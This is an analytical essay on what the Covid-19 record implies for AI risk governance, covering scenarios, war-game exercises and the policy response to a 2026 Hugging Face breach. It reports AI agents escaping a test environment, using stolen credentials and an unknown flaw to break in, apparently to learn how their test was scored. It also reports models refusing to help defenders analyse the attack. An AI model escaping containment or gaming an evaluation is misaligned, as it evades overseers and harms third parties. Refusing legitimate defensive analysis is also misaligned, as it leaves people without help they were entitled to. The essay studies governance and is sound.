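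Missing capacity and poor leadership are the hardest explanations to separate, because both contributed to the same deaths. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues, 2024), a research plan on what the pandemic can teach about global catastrophic risks, proposes looking for moments when a different decision could have changed the outcome, then asking what officials knew, what choices they had and whether they could have carried them out. The last question matters most here, because if an order to test everyone with symptoms in February 2020 would have failed for lack of working tests, the blame lies mainly with decisions made in earlier years and with the agencies.

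Rietveld and colleagues also describe a Dutch influenza exercise held in 2019, which dealt mainly with communication and coordination. Some of the participating health managers said in 2020 that it had been nothing like the real pandemic, and one remarked that an exercise has no "face". Their comments support the view that people must experience an epidemic before they take it seriously. But the exercise left little room for hard choices about whom to treat or what to close, and one that included more of them might have taught the managers more.

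## What the pandemic record implies for stories and exercises about AI risk

Researchers who worry about catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI) had good reason to watch how governments handled Covid-19. Experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, and most of the defences were cheap and well understood. A government that neglected those warnings might well neglect warnings about AI systems that nobody had built yet.

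### What AI researchers took from Covid-19

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made this case early in the pandemic in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She was writing about a future in which AI improves gradually instead of suddenly. Under the definition she used, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast. A slow takeoff is appealing because people could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem.

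Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them. Their lessons from SARS did not carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month while the virus was spreading in China, and most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020, people were still calling the danger overblown. She concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

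Another safety researcher was more optimistic in the comments. Covid-19 had raised new problems, such as worldwide shortages, but the researcher thought the causes of misalignment, in which AI systems act in ways their makers did not intend, would probably stay much the same as systems grew more powerful. Most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but might be quick enough for AI if they had years to decide. Governments could also stop companies from releasing dangerous AI systems, whereas health officials can usually only limit the damage from a new virus.

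The researcher soon conceded much of the point about new problems, after other readers replied that governments had also failed at familiar ones. The missing masks are evidence for their view. The argument about prevention is stronger, and is probably the best reason to expect AI to go better than Covid-19 did. But prevention means acting before anyone gets hurt, which governments had been bad at before the pandemic.

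A later comment under Krakovna's post was also hopeful. Governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so smaller AI disasters might give them practice for larger ones.

Rietveld and colleagues expected lessons from pandemics to apply to AI mainly in governance, communication and preparedness, since advice about masks is irrelevant to AI. They also noted that the world was, in principle, unusually well prepared for pandemics because it had health agencies, laboratories and research funding. Covid-19 is therefore a discouraging precedent for AI, which has far fewer such institutions.

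### AI 2027 and *Mission: Impossible*

The closest AI counterpart to *Contagion* is probably *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans. In one of its two endings, they kill almost everyone. According to the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the scenario is a best guess based on trends, war games and comments from experts.

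In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027". Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause even if the United States did.

People can read a scenario without acting on it. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes an administration that arrived intent on removing AI rules and changed course markedly only in April 2026. That month the AI company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at hacking that it alarmed security officials and bank regulators. In June Trump signed an order that invited companies to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release, but ruled out a compulsory licence. Mythos is a better explanation for the order than a story published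 14 months before it.

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's writers, correctly predicted that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism, partly because it was already improving especially fast at coding.

The evidence that a film influenced AI policy is slightly stronger. In 2023 President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". That October Biden signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

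Like Clinton when he read *The Cobra Event*, Biden was already worried when he saw the film. The White House had obtained voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies in July, the month the film came out, so the film did not prompt it to start work. Any effect the film had was short-lived, because Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### Can a vivid scenario mislead?

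Some critics worry less that officials will ignore a scenario like *AI 2027* than that they will believe it. People tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before. The chance of the whole sequence is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

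An official who prepared only for that sequence would be preparing for something that probably won't happen. *AI 2027*, Inference Magazine's review of the scenario, recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to persuade. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, offers policymakers a set of scenarios with ten endings in total. In one scenario, AI reaches technical limits and ends up doing useful but narrow work. A set like this is a better guide to planning than one frightening story, but it is probably harder to remember.

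Critics also complained that many readers took *AI 2027* as a warning about losing a race with China, which could encourage the haste its writers feared. Vance's answer to Douthat fits that complaint. Defenders replied that officials in Washington had worried about competition with China for years, and that it was remarkable for a vice president to discuss a pause at all. Both sides are probably right. Like the makers of *Contagion*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors could not control which lesson people took from their story, especially as they offered a forecast without policy recommendations.

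### Rehearsals for an AI emergency

One of the best-known tabletop exercises about AI is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that Shahar Avin, one of Rietveld's co-authors, helped to create. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the team playing the United States blocked all exports of computer chips to China. The moderator told them this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. Players can learn from such a session how a measure meant to slow a rival might start a war, which is hard to learn from a briefing on AI safety.

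RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises on a larger scale. Girven, one of the team, reports 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The sessions took more than 1,400 player hours, which is about 13 players per session if each lasted two hours. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten sessions with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, cover four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers, much as players did in Dark Winter.

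European governments have taken part too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. The report came out on 1 July 2026, 15 days before news of a real AI break-in. As with Event 201, it would be unfair to blame governments for not acting on the report in time.

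Numbers of players and hours show how much work went into these exercises, but not whether anyone later changed a plan or a budget. Some evidence about beliefs comes from participants' own accounts. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes playing a rogue AI in a game based on *AI 2027*, with about a dozen people around a conference table. The account resembles Keating's reaction to Dark Winter and is the same limited kind of evidence. Organisers could learn more by recording participants' intentions before a session and checking a year later what they had done.

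AI companies also hold rehearsals, according to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. In Raw Story's summary, *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were practising for a backlash from the public and Washington. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that disabled banking or the internet. A company that expects such a disaster should plan for it, but an exercise about the backlash starts even later than Cygnus did, after the chance to prevent the harm has passed.

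### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that the company suspected an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. METR, an independent evaluator, later concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

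Safety researchers had warned of such an event for years. In 2025 RAND published a 61-page report on the subject, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues. Kahn and Forlini write that people often dismissed these predictions as hypothetical or alarmist, and that some experts had expected nothing to change before a "Three Mile Island for AI", after the 1979 American nuclear accident. The break-in killed nobody, but it harmed a real company, so it qualifies as a small focusing event even under Birkland's strict definition.

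The table shows the main American responses up to early December 2026.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Members of the House | Proposed emergency shutdown powers and compulsory outside audits |
| 9 September | California | Enacted laws on certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies | Signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors |
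| October | Federal government | Set up a task force and issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI |
| Early December | Federal task force | Set a deadline of 31 December for companies to hire safety auditors |

The response was quick by the standards of the pandemic exercises. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, close to the two months that most institutions had taken to respond to Covid-19. But the accord was voluntary, and a company can also end its own pause in training whenever it likes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. In the House, 11 AI bills had passed committee by 17 September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

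Some of the proposals were ready before the break-in, which helps explain the speed. California's legislators had introduced both their bills in early 2025. One of the July bills in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down a dangerous model, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Such a detailed bill, published within days of the news, had probably been in preparation for some time. But a ready proposal was not enough in Washington, where the president and many in the majority party opposed regulation, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes.

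Other events besides the break-in also pushed politicians to act. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites sources who said the resignation was the main reason for talks between senators of both parties on a safety bill. The companies also disclosed further cases that month, including one in which OpenAI's agents had entered American and Australian government websites. The events of July therefore cannot be credited with everything that followed.

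Several politicians complained that they still didn't know what had happened. The Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Casar, a Democratic congressman, told the company that its answers to him were insufficient and that it had not released the logs he requested. OpenAI pointed to its own technical reports and two outside assessments. British ministers published less than that about Cygnus in the first three years after it.

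California's lawsuit could have more force than the accord. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" under state law because it knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the risky practices. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, which may be true but also suggests that the problem was no surprise.

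The public was paying attention by then. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Because the question combined the two, some of those voters may have been thinking about noise from a nearby data centre rather than about AI. Democrats won both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the likely next speaker had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers.

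### Where the comparison with pandemics fails

The pandemic record isn't enough to predict what will happen with AI, because the two risks differ in ways that matter to governments. Insurers could estimate the danger of influenza from past outbreaks, and the loss estimates discussed earlier differ by a factor of only about eight. There are no past AI catastrophes to base estimates on, and in 2020 people who worked on AI risk gave chances of disaster from about 1% to 75%, often over different periods. A finance minister can't easily compare such numbers with the price of a programme, and an exercise can't supply the missing data because its designers choose how bad the crisis is.

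Pandemics also had standing agencies. A state epidemiologist who saw an odd cluster of cases knew whom to call, even if that official lacked money or tests. Governments have begun to build institutions for AI, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped to develop the European exercises. But the American government has had to improvise, and it was able to stop a model quickly by using a law meant for other purposes. In June 2026, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, officials used export controls to restrict both models, and Anthropic had to disable them for everyone. The officials lifted the controls two weeks later.

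Experts broadly agreed that responding to a respiratory virus meant finding cases, protecting health workers and making a vaccine. The Hugging Face break-in led to nearly opposite recommendations. When the company's staff tried to study the attack, leading American models refused, because requests to analyse an attack look much like requests to carry one out. The staff turned to a Chinese model that they could run on their own servers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that defenders needed open models without restrictions. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, expected governments to restrict open models instead, and thought they would then owe companies more protection from attack. More rehearsals may not resolve this disagreement, but they could show the drawbacks of each policy.

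AI could also be easier to control because a small number of companies build the most powerful systems, so governments know whom to inspect, restrain or sue, whereas a virus from an animal market has no owner. But those companies have money and influence. They also give some of the loudest warnings, which leads many people to suspect them of advertising how powerful their products are. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Dark Winter's designers faced complaints about their assumptions, but they did not sell the thing they were warning about.

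### What AI exercises could borrow

The pandemic scripts tended to miss practical details like the refusals at Hugging Face. As with the CDC's faulty test kits, a functional exercise is more likely than a tabletop exercise to reveal the problem, if security staff investigate a simulated attack with the tools and permissions they actually have.

Scripts should also spend more time on the middle of a crisis. For AI, that might mean the third week after an attack on the banks, when payments work only in some places, engineers aren't sure which machines are clean, and the company that built the model says it needs another month to find the cause. Somebody has to decide whether hospitals should keep using the same company's software. Decisions like this make for less drama than a rogue superintelligence, but a government could prepare for them now.

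Each finding then needs an owner and a deadline, which the actions from Exercise Alice lacked. The federal task force has made a start by telling companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the task force must also assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its launch, by about the start of February 2027. But a company can hire an auditor without repairing anything, so it would be better to set a deadline for repairing the faults the auditor finds.

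Some proposed deadlines are also slow for such a fast-moving technology. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give a federal agency a year to write security standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, prefer the SAFE AI Act, a draft with supporters in both parties that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow officials to block dangerous models. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, two years after the Hugging Face breach. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost at once, and it probably should come first.

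Exercise designers should also take care not to steer money towards the case they depict, as Dark Winter helped to do with smallpox. A government that had played only RAND's virus scenario might buy vaccines and overlook the network security that a cyberattack scenario would have prompted. RAND's use of nine scenarios is a sensible protection against this, provided that the same officials see several of them. The most useful measures would help in nearly all of the scenarios, as masks and laboratories do in most epidemics. For AI, these probably include compulsory incident reporting, staff who can examine a model independently, and clear authority to stop one.

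Real incidents can steer policy too. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have organisations keep an inventory of the agents on their systems and tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. These measures fit the events of July well, but would do less about an AI that helped someone design a virus. Voters' anger about data centres could have a similar effect. In September California also passed seven laws on data centres' energy and water use. These may be worthwhile, but they do nothing to keep an agent inside its test environment.

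Publishing the findings would help outsiders check what anyone had done about them, but the lawsuit against OpenAI complicates this. A company that has rehearsed a disaster will find it harder to argue in court that it could not have foreseen one. That gives it a reason to fix the faults, but also to keep the rehearsal secret or not hold it. Legislators could make secrecy and avoidance less likely by requiring companies to hold exercises and report the results to a regulator, with a public version that leaves out details useful to attackers.
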